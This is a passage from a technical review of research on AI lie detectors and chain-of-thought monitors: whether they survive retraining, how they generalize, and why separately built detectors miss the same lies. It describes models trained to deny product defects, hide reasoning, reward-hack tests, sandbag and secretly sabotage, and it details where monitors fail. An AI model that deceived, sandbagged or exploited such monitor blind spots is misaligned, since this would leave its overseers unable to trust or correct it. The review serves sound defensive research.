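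Eight of the ten large rises were among the first nine cases, nearly all of which went from a base model to a chat model. The other nine cases were mostly updates to models that had already had some post-training. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two sets, so they don't attribute the difference to the kind of update. They describe two concurrent studies with similar results. One found that updates to a post-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to a base model did. The other tested frozen probes during the post-training of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B and found that most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations.

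Updates change the spread of the scores as well as their average, so a developer can't fix the threshold by adding the average shift to it. Shire and Kim also tested probes at other layers, and in 120 of those cases the false-alarm rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5. The change in the mean score of harmless prompts accounted for the new rate, to within that same factor, in only 32 of the 120. Including the change in spread raised this to 103.

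The content of the new training data may matter more than the amount of training. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Alpaca's ordinary requests and, separately, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety examples. After 25 steps on the safety data, the average activation for harmless prompts had moved 51 units, where one unit is the standard deviation of a single coordinate. This movement was almost perpendicular to the probe's direction (cosine 0.04), but about 2 units of it still lay along the probe. Training on Alpaca moved the average by 29 units, with only about 0.04 along the probe. At the worst layer, the false-alarm rate reached 21 times its target after the safety training and 1.6 times after Alpaca. The errors were largest at 25 steps, the shortest run.

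Shire and Kim tentatively suggest that safety training pushes harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. If so, training a model to be honest might disturb a lie probe more than training it to write better code would, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Resetting the threshold takes little work. Shire and Kim rescored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and chose the new threshold from those scores, which brought the false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target in all of the first nine cases. Recall didn't always return to its old level. For the chat version of Mistral 7B, it fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% at the new threshold on one data set, and from 71.3% to 62.6% on another. So the update had damaged the detector's ranking somewhat, though AUROC barely changed. Shire and Kim don't report the effect of resetting the threshold in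 the case where recall had halved.

Retraining a model changes the text that a lie probe scores, because the probe scores the model's own replies. A harmful-prompt probe avoids this problem because it scores text that users write. Honest replies saved from the old checkpoint may therefore give the wrong threshold for a lie probe on the new one, even if the developer runs them through the new model. Shire and Kim mention a similar problem in one of the concurrent studies, where resetting the threshold restored the false-alarm rate only if the harmless inputs came from the same population as the original ones. Collecting fresh honest replies from the new checkpoint would be safer.

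### Whether the ranking survives

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured rotation directly, again for harmful requests. The training examples came from XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with safe ones containing the same alarming words, such as killing a person and killing a Python process. Tsatsos fitted a probe to each of four base models, then applied it unchanged to the developer's chat version of that model and to a reasoning model made from it by distillation, which means training the base model on text that a stronger model wrote.

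The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts, which Tsatsos had not used for training.

By the cosine rule above, a 30° rotation should leave 87% of the separation. On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a refitted probe achieved, always more than the measured angle predicted. This may be because the difference between safe and unsafe prompts gained a component perpendicular to *w*, which would change the angle but not the scores. Directions unrelated to safety, such as one for whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts. The angle is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works, and a developer learns more by testing the probe.

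The threshold was less robust here too. At their default setting, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them on the distilled models.

Tsatsos had also planned to test models trained only by reinforcement learning, but the available checkpoints had hardly changed. The cosine similarity between a prompt's activations before and after training was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. Those checkpoints would therefore have barely tested whether a frozen probe still works after training.

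Duan found much more damage. Duan fitted probes to two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and prompts that a model should refuse, then updated the models in twelve ways. Quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases, whichever type was used. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. In about one case in seven after fine-tuning, AUROC ended up below 0.70.

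How well a probe held up depended heavily on what it detected. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for the personal-data probes and in 8% for the refusal probes. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove personal data from text. Recall also fell more than AUROC. For the harmful-request probes, the median loss was 0.024 in AUROC but ten percentage points in recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

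It isn't clear why Duan's probes lost so much more than the others. Shire and Kim leave the difference unexplained because the models, tasks and training data all differ. Duan's probes also used only the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim, like Tsatsos, averaged over several tokens, which could make a probe less sensitive to changes at any one position. In a small comparison of twelve cases, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that used the model's response, as lie probes do, and by 0.030 for probes that used the prompt.

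The updated models usually still contained the information that the probes needed. When Duan fitted new probes to these models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same text through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the frozen probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried the same idea with two kinds of map. With one of them, the false-alarm rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case, so a developer who repairs a probe this way still has to check its threshold.

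Over a longer stretch of training, a detector's design can matter more than its age. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) followed detectors through the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. These detectors predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly, not whether it would lie. One design was a small separate network that read the model's activations. A version trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.764 at that checkpoint and 0.751 at the last one, where a version trained at step 1,400,000 reached 0.778. A second design made small adjustments to the model's own weights, and its AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.568 over the same period. Liu and colleagues think the adjustments became obsolete as the weights they were made for changed.

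They also simulated a damaged checkpoint by adding random noise to the weights. The model's average success rate fell from 50% to 29%, but the detector's average prediction fell only from 52% to 46%. AUROC fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.760, so the detector could still tell easier questions from harder ones, but its scores now overestimated how often the model would succeed.

### Truth, refusal and belief

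Probes for the truth of a statement are closer to lie detection, although a model can read a false statement without lying. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, computed a truth direction for Llama 3.1 8B by subtracting its average activation on false statements from its average on true ones. The statements covered simple facts, such as which country a city is in. They used the base model's direction as a probe on the chat model, testing each time on a kind of fact they had left out of the training examples. This probe's accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points below to 3.8 points above that of a probe fitted to the chat model itself.

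The direction for refusing requests didn't carry over in the same way. In a test with 100 harmless requests, the chat model refused all of them when its own refusal direction was added to its activations, but only eight when the base model's direction was added instead.

This may still be compatible with Duan's finding that refusal probes were the most stable, because Du and colleagues tested whether a direction could cause refusals, while Duan tested whether a probe could distinguish prompts that deserve refusal from those that don't. Duan also started from chat models, which had already learned to refuse. A direction can stop controlling a behaviour and still help detect what usually triggers it, so a failed steering experiment doesn't show that a detector has failed.

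After a model is retrained, a truth probe that still works on simple facts may miss particular kinds of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared base and chat models on several kinds of truth and on sycophantic lying, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. Probes generalized between sycophantic lies and the other kinds much better in base models than in chat models, and the probe directions were more similar in base models. This comparison did not test one model's probe on the other, but it suggests that an old probe could still do well on statements about cities even if post-training has made it worse at detecting sycophantic lies.

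Retraining can also change what the model believes, in which case a lower score for a truth probe may be correct. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents to give them new beliefs and habits. As a side effect, the models began to treat unrelated fictional things as real. Afterward, Qwen3 14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%.

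Nutter and colleagues fitted truth probes to the original models and tested them, without refitting, on statements about whether various people, companies and products exist. On Qwen3 14B, AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after they trained the chat model directly on the documents. It fell only to 0.75 when they used grafting, which means training the base model on the documents and adding the resulting weight changes to the chat model. Further training to make the models hide their new behavior raised AUROC to 0.75 for the directly trained model and 0.83 for the grafted one. On Llama 3.3 70B, AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout.

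The probe may have scored lower on Qwen3 14B because it became worse at reading the model's beliefs, or because it correctly read beliefs that had become false. The models' own answers suggest that their beliefs changed, but AUROC measured against the facts can't distinguish between these explanations. A developer testing a frozen lie detector therefore needs to recheck what the new checkpoint believes before labelling its false statements as lies.

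Whether an old probe still works may also depend on which token it reads. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared how well six base models and their post-trained versions could tell whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not. To find where post-training had changed the answers, Laubrock took two models with checkpoints from each stage of post-training and copied activations from one checkpoint into another. From the middle layers onwards, copying activations at the tokens after the text, where the model reads the question and prepares its answer, transferred the change in the answers. Copying activations at the text's own tokens did not.

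Laubrock repeated this with the truth of statements, including negated ones. Probes classified the statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected them. By the middle layers, that change was again at the tokens after the statement. Copying activations shows what drives an answer, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether frozen probes keep working. If lies behave similarly, a probe applied to the statement may be more likely to keep working after an update than one applied where the model answers a question about the statement, such as Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe.

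### When the lies themselves change

A rotation can't affect a detector that reads text, but the detector's recall can still change when the model starts telling different lies or writing about them differently. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, using monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

The researchers started with a version of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which they had trained on invented documents. When acting as a customer-support agent, the model often denied that a product had a defect and kept its reasons out of its written reasoning. The researchers then trained it further, rewarding reasoning that was more informative about its answer. The reward didn't depend on the monitor's verdicts, which avoids the separate problems that arise when a developer trains a model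 against its detector.

The monitor's recall on false denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Over the same training, the share of conversations about defective products in which the model denied the defect fell from 55.6% to 24.5%. Applied to 1,000 such conversations, these rates give the following numbers:

| | False denials | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 556 | 220 | 336 |
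| After further training | 245 | 228 | 17 |

The monitor caught almost the same number of lies before and after retraining. Recall rose because nearly all the missed lies disappeared. Some of the denials that the monitor used to miss may have become easier to detect, or the model may have stopped making them. Anwar and colleagues see signs of both. A developer could learn more by comparing the same scenarios before and after retraining and checking whether the previously missed denials are now caught or have been replaced by honest answers.

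A second experiment, on programming tasks, gives clearer evidence that the remaining cases became easier to detect. The model had learned to write code that passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones, and to conceal this in its reasoning. After the model was retrained, a frozen monitor's recall on these cheating solutions, which are not necessarily lies, rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The share of cheating solutions fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, yet in 1,000 attempts the monitor would have caught about 100 of them after the retraining, compared with about 12 before.

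### What frozen, recalibrated and refitted detectors reveal

The developer can find out what an update did to an old probe by running three versions of it on the new checkpoint's lies: frozen, frozen with a threshold reset on that checkpoint's honest replies, and refitted. Suppose retraining both rotates the lies by 30° and lowers all scores by 1.5, in the idealized example from the start of this section:

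| Version of the old detector | Recall on the new checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Frozen, with the old threshold | 11% |
| Frozen, with a reset threshold | 61% |
| Refitted | 75% |

The first row, together with the measured false-alarm rate, shows how much protection the developer has if nobody does anything after the update. The wrong threshold accounts for the 50-point difference between the first and second rows.

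The 14-point gap between the second and third rows is the performance lost by keeping the old direction. This comparison is useful even when the frozen probe seems to have lost nothing. In Tsatsos's study, several frozen probes did better on the new model than they had on the old one, but the refitted probe still had a higher AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.033. The new models had become easier to probe, and the frozen probes missed part of that improvement.

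Refitting a probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions takes little more work than resetting its threshold, because the labels come from the instructions and the developer can reuse the same text. To refit a probe trained on the model's own lies, the developer must collect and label new lies from the retrained model.

If the refitted probe also does much worse than the old one did on the old checkpoint, the main problem isn't the threshold or the direction, and refitting the same way again won't fix it. The new lies may be of a kind the training examples don't cover, some labels may be wrong, or a linear probe at that layer may no longer be able to separate lies from honest statements.

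The frozen probe may catch few lies that the refitted one misses. In the idealized example, if the scores within each group vary equally in every direction, the refitted probe catches about 750 of 1,000 lies. The frozen probe with a reset threshold catches about 610, and the refitted probe misses only about 24 of those. Real probes may overlap less. None of the studies above appears to report which cases both probes caught.

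## How training examples decide which lies a detector catches

Two detectors built by the same method for the same checkpoint can catch different lies if they were trained on different examples. In most tests, detectors did very well on the kinds of lie in their training data and much worse on other kinds, sometimes worse than guessing. Two studies found that detectors generalized more broadly, though their tests may have been easier.

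### How a detector learns the wrong thing

Fitting a classifier means finding weights that separate the lies in the training set from the honest statements. The classifier can use any feature that separates them, even one unrelated to deception. Suppose every lie in the training set falsely denies knowing something, and every honest statement is a correct answer. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 1 when a statement contradicts what the model believes, and another is 1 when the statement denies knowledge. Either coordinate separates the training set perfectly, so the fitted classifier might give the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2.

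| Statement | Contradicts belief | Denies knowledge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False denial of knowledge (training lie) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Correct answer (training honest statement) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest denial of knowledge | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the probe catches every false denial and misses every false answer. On a new test set with only false answers and honest denials, every honest statement scores higher than every lie, so the AUROC is 0, even though part of the probe tracks what the model believes.

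Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, built a detector that behaved much like this one. They had Llama 3.3 70B play six honest characters and four who hide what they know, and used the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups as the direction of a probe. They tested it on Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models. In one part of the benchmark, the model lies mostly by denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question.

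The probe flagged 88% of the lies in that part, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials of knowledge and none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge. The result looked respectable because honest denials made up only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies, which kept the overall false-alarm rate to about 6%. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

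To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The probe's AUROC on these was 0.712, no better than some random directions could achieve, since the best 2.5% of 1,000 random directions scored 0.733 or more.

They then built a second probe by comparing questions that the model could answer with questions that nobody could. They wrote the same denial into the model's reply to every question, so the wording could no longer distinguish the two groups. This probe scored 0.793 on the identical replies. A similar probe also beat the random directions clearly on Mistral's lies and narrowly on Qwen's, but not on Gemma's, where there were only 34 lies to test. The lies and honest denials still answered different questions, so some of the remaining signal may come from the questions themselves.

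### Which part of the training data matters

In the 2,000 instruction-pair probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained, AUROC depended far more on the choice of instructions than on the facts placed after them. On Gemma 2 9B, the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%, with most of the rest unexplained. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. A newer detector trained with the old instructions and more facts will therefore probably resemble the older one, while one trained with new instructions may be quite different.

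These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor and on the three datasets they used for scoring. None of those datasets covers denying knowledge, where the choice of layer can matter a great deal. On the part of Liars' Bench that does, Al Zami and colleagues found that the same recipe gave an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.936 at layer 40.

Natarajan and colleagues next wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, bluffing and concealment. The pair for concealment, for example, told the model either to be open about the basis for its claims or to hide how it knew things. They also wrote 34 pairs that varied the general wording without aiming at any type. On ten datasets of lies told by Gemma 2 9B, they compared three ways of choosing a probe:

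| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction pair | 0.689 | |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on 150 held-out examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| The best of the 16 for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gains in the last row varied widely. On a game in which the model tries to convince someone of a falsehood, AUROC rose only from 0.984 to 0.985. On questions from the benchmark MASK, where the model is under pressure to misstate facts it knows, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. The best probe on MASK was trained using instructions to give the convenient answer even if it was inaccurate.

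The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound on what a developer could get by matching these 16 probes to datasets. The researchers picked and scored the best probe for each dataset using the same labelled examples, so luck will have raised some of the winning scores. The smallest dataset had 27 lies and 27 honest replies, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. If all 16 probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 0.13 above the true value on average. The real effect of luck is smaller, because the probes make similar errors and the other datasets are larger. In deployment, developers would also have to choose a probe without knowing which kind of lie the model will tell next.

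Other detectors could do better than 0.797. Probes trained on part of each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

Two further tests suggest that some of the specialisation is real. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of the 16 probes on half of a dataset, the same probe came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. In the second test, they generated new lies of each type. The probe meant for a type ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, when three would be expected by chance. It beat the original probe on 12 types. For some types, such as evasion and hoaxes, many of the other probes also did well.

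Detectors trained on differently named kinds of deception can still give similar scores. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85, so a developer who ran all six would get much less variety than the names suggest. These correlations include honest replies as well as lies, so they don't show how many lies all six would miss.

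### What happens on new kinds of lie

Hopkins and colleagues tested a much more flexible kind of detector, made by fine-tuning models from Google's Gemma 3 family to classify whether a reply was a lie. They collected about 200,000 labelled replies in 12 settings, in which models misstated facts, pretended to be unable to do things, agreed with users' mistakes or gave false accounts of their reasoning. They trained the detectors on about 5,000 examples from half the types of lie and tested them on the other half.

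The detector's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lies in its training data. On new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and combining more of the datasets didn't improve transfer.

When detectors did transfer, it was between lies that were similar on the surface. Detectors trained on models falsely denying an ability also did well on models deliberately playing bad chess. Both are forms of sandbagging, which means pretending to be less capable. Detectors trained on factual lies did not do well on role-play.

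Some of the "lies" may not have been lies. In one setting, a star marked a wrong answer, and the model chose that answer and then justified it without mentioning the star. If the model had no access to why it chose the answer, it wasn't hiding anything, and a detector could only learn what replies in this setting look like. Hopkins and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the poor transfer. They also suggest that some replies were reflexes, or that role-play changed what the model believed, but they didn't test any of these explanations.

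Collecting more examples of one kind of lie doesn't help a detector catch other kinds either. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* tested probes trained on lies that Liars' Bench models told under direct instruction. With 3,000 transcripts and full access to the hidden layers, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on others. As the number of transcripts grew, AUROC on the other kinds held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then fell slightly, while AUROC on the original kind kept rising.

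The training examples may contain information that the probe doesn't use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play lies and tested it on sandbagging, using Llama 3.1 8B, and got an AUROC of 0.606. They then broke the role-play activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and restricted the probe to about 14 of these. They used labelled sandbagging examples to choose the components, but still fitted the weights only to role-play lies. This raised the AUROC to about 0.83.

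So the role-play examples were enough to learn a direction that worked on sandbagging, but ordinary fitting produced a different one. Finding the useful components was much harder without sandbagging labels. When a language model chose them from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, AUROC on sandbagging reached only 0.662. The same method did better on reports about insider trading, raising AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881.

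### Reversed rankings

A detector that has learned the wrong cue can do worse than guessing. After entering a lie-detection contest called Aletheia's Quest in July 2026, the research group EleutherAI ran five linear probes on 28 datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but was significantly reversed on at least one new dataset, meaning it tended to rate lies as more honest than truths. The number of reversals alone isn't strong evidence, because at the usual 5% level, a useless probe tested on 28 datasets has about an even chance of at least one significant reversal.

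Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging have tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. On five open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, their AUROCs were between 0.16 and 0.27, with standard errors below 0.02, which is much further below 0.5 than chance could explain. The role-play examples were free-form conversations and the sandbagging examples were multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned a feature of style that was associated with lying in the conversations but with honesty in the multiple-choice answers.

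The lowest of these results, 0.157, was for Llama 3.1 8B at a layer about a quarter of the way through the model. Yoo and Skapars got 0.606 with the same model and pair of datasets at a layer about halfway through. The methods may have differed in other ways too, but the choice of datasets alone doesn't determine whether a probe reverses.

Role-play can also lead a detector to flag honest replies. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the original probe flags the answer, while a probe trained on instructions to state the opposite of the facts doesn't. The researchers suspect that the original probe scores truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That would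 help explain its AUROC of 0.374 on MASK.

Multiplying a reversed detector's scores by −1 raises an AUROC of 0.2 to 0.8. But the developer needs labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know that the detector has reversed, and flipping the sign would make it fail on the lies it already ranks correctly.

Averaging in a reversed detector hurts performance more than averaging in a useless one. Suppose detector A separates one kind of lie from honest statements by 2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.92 and a recall of 37% at a 1% false-alarm rate. A developer scales detector B's scores to the same spread and averages the two detectors' scores. If the scores are normally distributed and independent among both lies and honest statements, the average has an AUROC of Φ((*d*_A + *d*_B) / 2), where *d*_A and *d*_B are the detectors' separations in standard deviations.

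| Detector B on these lies | Separation | AUROC of B alone | AUROC of the average | Recall of the average at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 42% |
| Useless | 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 18% |
| Reversed | −1 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 5% |

Even a useless detector halves recall here because it adds noise, and a reversed one also cancels part of A's signal. Detector B might still be excellent on another kind of lie, and a developer who tested it only on that kind would have no reason to leave it out.

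### Evidence for broader detectors

Larger and more varied training sets can produce detectors that work in unfamiliar settings. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, including ordinary chats, deception games and agents misreporting the results of their tools. They balanced the transcripts between honest and deceptive replies, and nearly all the labels could be checked against the transcript or common knowledge.

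They trained several types of probe on this data and tested them on SHADE-Arena, in which an agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, slightly higher than the best judge that saw only the agent's actions. AUROC kept rising with more training data, up to the full set of about 153,000 examples. On the largest Qwen model, going from 39,000 to 153,000 examples raised it by 0.003 to 0.010, depending on the type of probe.

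Adding more kinds of data helped much less than adding more examples. With the number of examples held at 39,000, using all 28 kinds instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. With 6,000 examples, using several kinds sometimes beat using one, by up to 0.049. But in 19 of the 28 kinds, the user asks whether the model was truthful and the model answers, so the number of kinds may overstate how varied the examples are.

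Al Zami and colleagues found that pooling datasets improved detection on Liars' Bench. Probes trained on a single dataset had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on every dataset except the one being tested averaged 0.850. For Llama, training on 3,285 of the model's own lies and honest answers raised average AUROC by 0.100 over training on instruction pairs.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports a signature of lying that carries over between models and languages. One version needs no training. It measures how spread out a reply's activations are, using

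residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values).

The measure is based on singular values, which show how much of the activations' variation lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. It is higher when eight directions capture less of that variation. In three small chat models, every lie tested scored higher than the honest answer to the same question. A single reply is harder to judge because honest mistakes also scored higher than correct answers on the smallest model.

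Nyoma made a probe that can move between models by describing each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 fixed prompts, which gives every model the same 48 coordinates. Probes trained on one of three model families had an average AUROC of 0.933 on the other two. The average fell to 0.821 when the way of eliciting lies also changed, from role-play to a bluffing game or the reverse. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a probe trained on English lies about capital cities had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

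The prompts that produced lies were longer than those that produced honest answers, so Nyoma padded the honest ones to the same length. Probes still transferred between languages and between Qwen and SmolLM2, but AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The padding affected Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so this test can't show whether the original 0.96 depended on length. All the lies in these transfer tests came from instructions to play a role or bluff, and a probe might detect those instructions in any language without detecting deception.

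### Why the results disagree

The studies that found poor transfer changed more between training and testing than those that found good transfer.

| Study | Training examples | New in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and colleagues | About 5,000 replies from half the types of lie | The other types of lie | 0.70–0.75 |
| *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* | 3,000 transcripts of instructed lies and honest replies | Lies under other kinds of pressure or instruction | 0.67 on average |
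| Hollinsworth and colleagues | About 153,000 transcripts of 28 kinds | Sabotage by agents, followed by a familiar kind of question | Up to 0.987 |
| Nyoma | Instructed lies about simple facts | Another language | 1.000 |
| Nyoma | Instructed lies about simple facts | Another model family and type of prompt | 0.82 on average |

The probes from Hollinsworth and colleagues may be so effective because of the follow-up question. After each step, the researchers asked the agent something like "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", inserted "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and compared the probe's scores. The agent's actions were unlike the training examples, but the probe was still scoring an answer to a question about the model's own conduct, as in most of its training. The training data also paired both honest and deceptive first replies with both honest and deceptive follow-up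 answers, so the probe couldn't succeed just by learning to detect the word "No".

A larger model may help, but it isn't enough. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. Yet probes transferred poorly on Liars' Bench models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, which are much larger than the models in Nyoma's tests.

Cleaner labels could account for some of the difference. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong. Hopkins and colleagues didn't fully trust their labels even after reviewing them, so some of the apparent failures on new types of lies may be disagreements about what counts as a lie.

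The harder test in *Telling FIBS* used models trained to hide a goal and deny having it, including seven from Cooney and colleagues, who had found probes ineffective on them. The new probes had AUROCs of at least 0.90 on five of eight models, but only 0.63 on one trained to do badly at mathematics in English. They did about as well as reading the probability that the model itself gave to admitting the lie (median AUROC 0.908 for the probes and 0.913 for the probability). This supports broader transfer, but the follow-up question may explain much of the probes' success. Researchers could help separate its effect from that of the training data by training one detector on the *FIBS* data and another on the lies from Hopkins and colleagues, then testing each on both datasets with and without the question.

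### Useful specialisation or an accidental cue

If an old detector catches 100 lies that the new one misses, and 80 of them are false denials of knowledge, the developer should collect honest denials and check how many the old detector flags. If it flags 5% of them, it has probably learned something useful about this kind of lie, but if it flags 95%, as the probe from Al Zami and colleagues did, it is detecting denials whether or not they are honest.

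The developer should also check the pattern on fresh lies, because sorting 100 lies into enough categories will make a detector appear to specialise by chance. The claim that a detector specialises is stronger if the developer predicts the speciality from the training examples before seeing the results, and if a second detector built from different examples of the same kind catches the same lies. The split-half and generated-lie tests by Natarajan and colleagues are partial versions of this check.

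Judges can pick up cues from outside the reply. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B reliably answered correctly and 60 that it reliably got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply claiming not to know the answer. Three judges distinguished the false denials from the honest ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. The replies were identical, so the signal had to come from the questions. One judge's ability to answer a question correctly predicted the label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges were probably using their own ability to answer each question to estimate whether Gemma could, which works only if both models can answer roughly the same questions.

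A cue can still be useful where it reliably accompanies lies. On the knowledge questions in Liars' Bench, about half of the denial-based probe's flags were correct, because false denials were nearly as common as honest ones. If honest denials were a hundred times as common as they were, fewer than 1% of its flags on denials would be correct. Retraining a model to admit ignorance more often could therefore make such a detector much less useful, even if the model's lies stayed the same.

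## Lies that several generations of detectors all miss

Detectors built separately, each from its own sample of training examples, often miss the same lies, because some lies are hard for every detector built in a similar way. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s, while trying to make control systems safer by running several separately written programs side by side.

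Tests have since suggested that deception detectors may share several blind spots: lies that a model learned in training, deception that nobody asked for, and true but misleading statements. But the studies report each detector's results separately, so they don't show how many lies several detectors all missed. A miss also isn't always the detector's fault, because the researchers may have labelled an honest statement as a lie or counted something as deception that the detector was never meant to find.

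### Why separate training doesn't make misses independent

Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) models programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Their model also applies to detectors if building one is like drawing at random from all the detectors that one training recipe could produce from different examples. For a lie *x*, let *t*(*x*) be the probability that a detector drawn this way misses it. A blatant lie might have a *t* of 0.05 and a subtle one 0.8.

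1. For a random detector and a random lie, the chance of a miss is the average of *t*(*x*) over all lies, E[*t*].
2. Two detectors drawn separately miss the same lie *x* with probability *t*(*x*)², because for any one lie the two draws have no bearing on each other.
3. Averaged over all lies, the chance that both miss is E[*t*²].
4. The variance of *t* is E[*t*²] − E[*t*]², so the chance that both miss is E[*t*]² + Var(*t*).

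The first term, E[*t*]², is what the joint miss rate would be if misses were independent across all lies. Since a variance can't be negative, two detectors from the same recipe share at least that many misses on average, and more whenever some lies are harder than others.

Suppose detectors miss half of the lies 10% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. The average miss rate is 40%. Each half is 0.3 away from that average, so the variance is 0.09, and two detectors both miss 0.16 + 0.09 = 25% of lies. With more detectors the gap widens:

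| Number of detectors | Lies that all of them miss | If misses were independent across all lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% |
| 3 | 17% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.01% |

Nearly all the lies that five detectors miss come from the harder half. A sixth detector would catch only 30% of them, compared with 60% of all lies. If some lies had a *t* of 1, no number of detectors built from this recipe would catch them.

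Assuming independence can be even more misleading when misses are rare. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give an example in which a program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many, because nearly all the failures fall on a few hard inputs. Similarly, two detectors that each catch 99% of lies may both miss far more than the one lie in 10,000 expected under independence.

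Littlewood and colleagues point out that difficulty depends on how people develop the programs as well as on the inputs. Similarly, a lie about a hidden goal could have a low *t* for probes trained on hidden goals but a high *t* for probes trained on instructed lies, because those probes often transfer poorly to other kinds of lies. Rebuilding a detector can change *t* only if the training examples or the method are different.

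### Methods with different weaknesses

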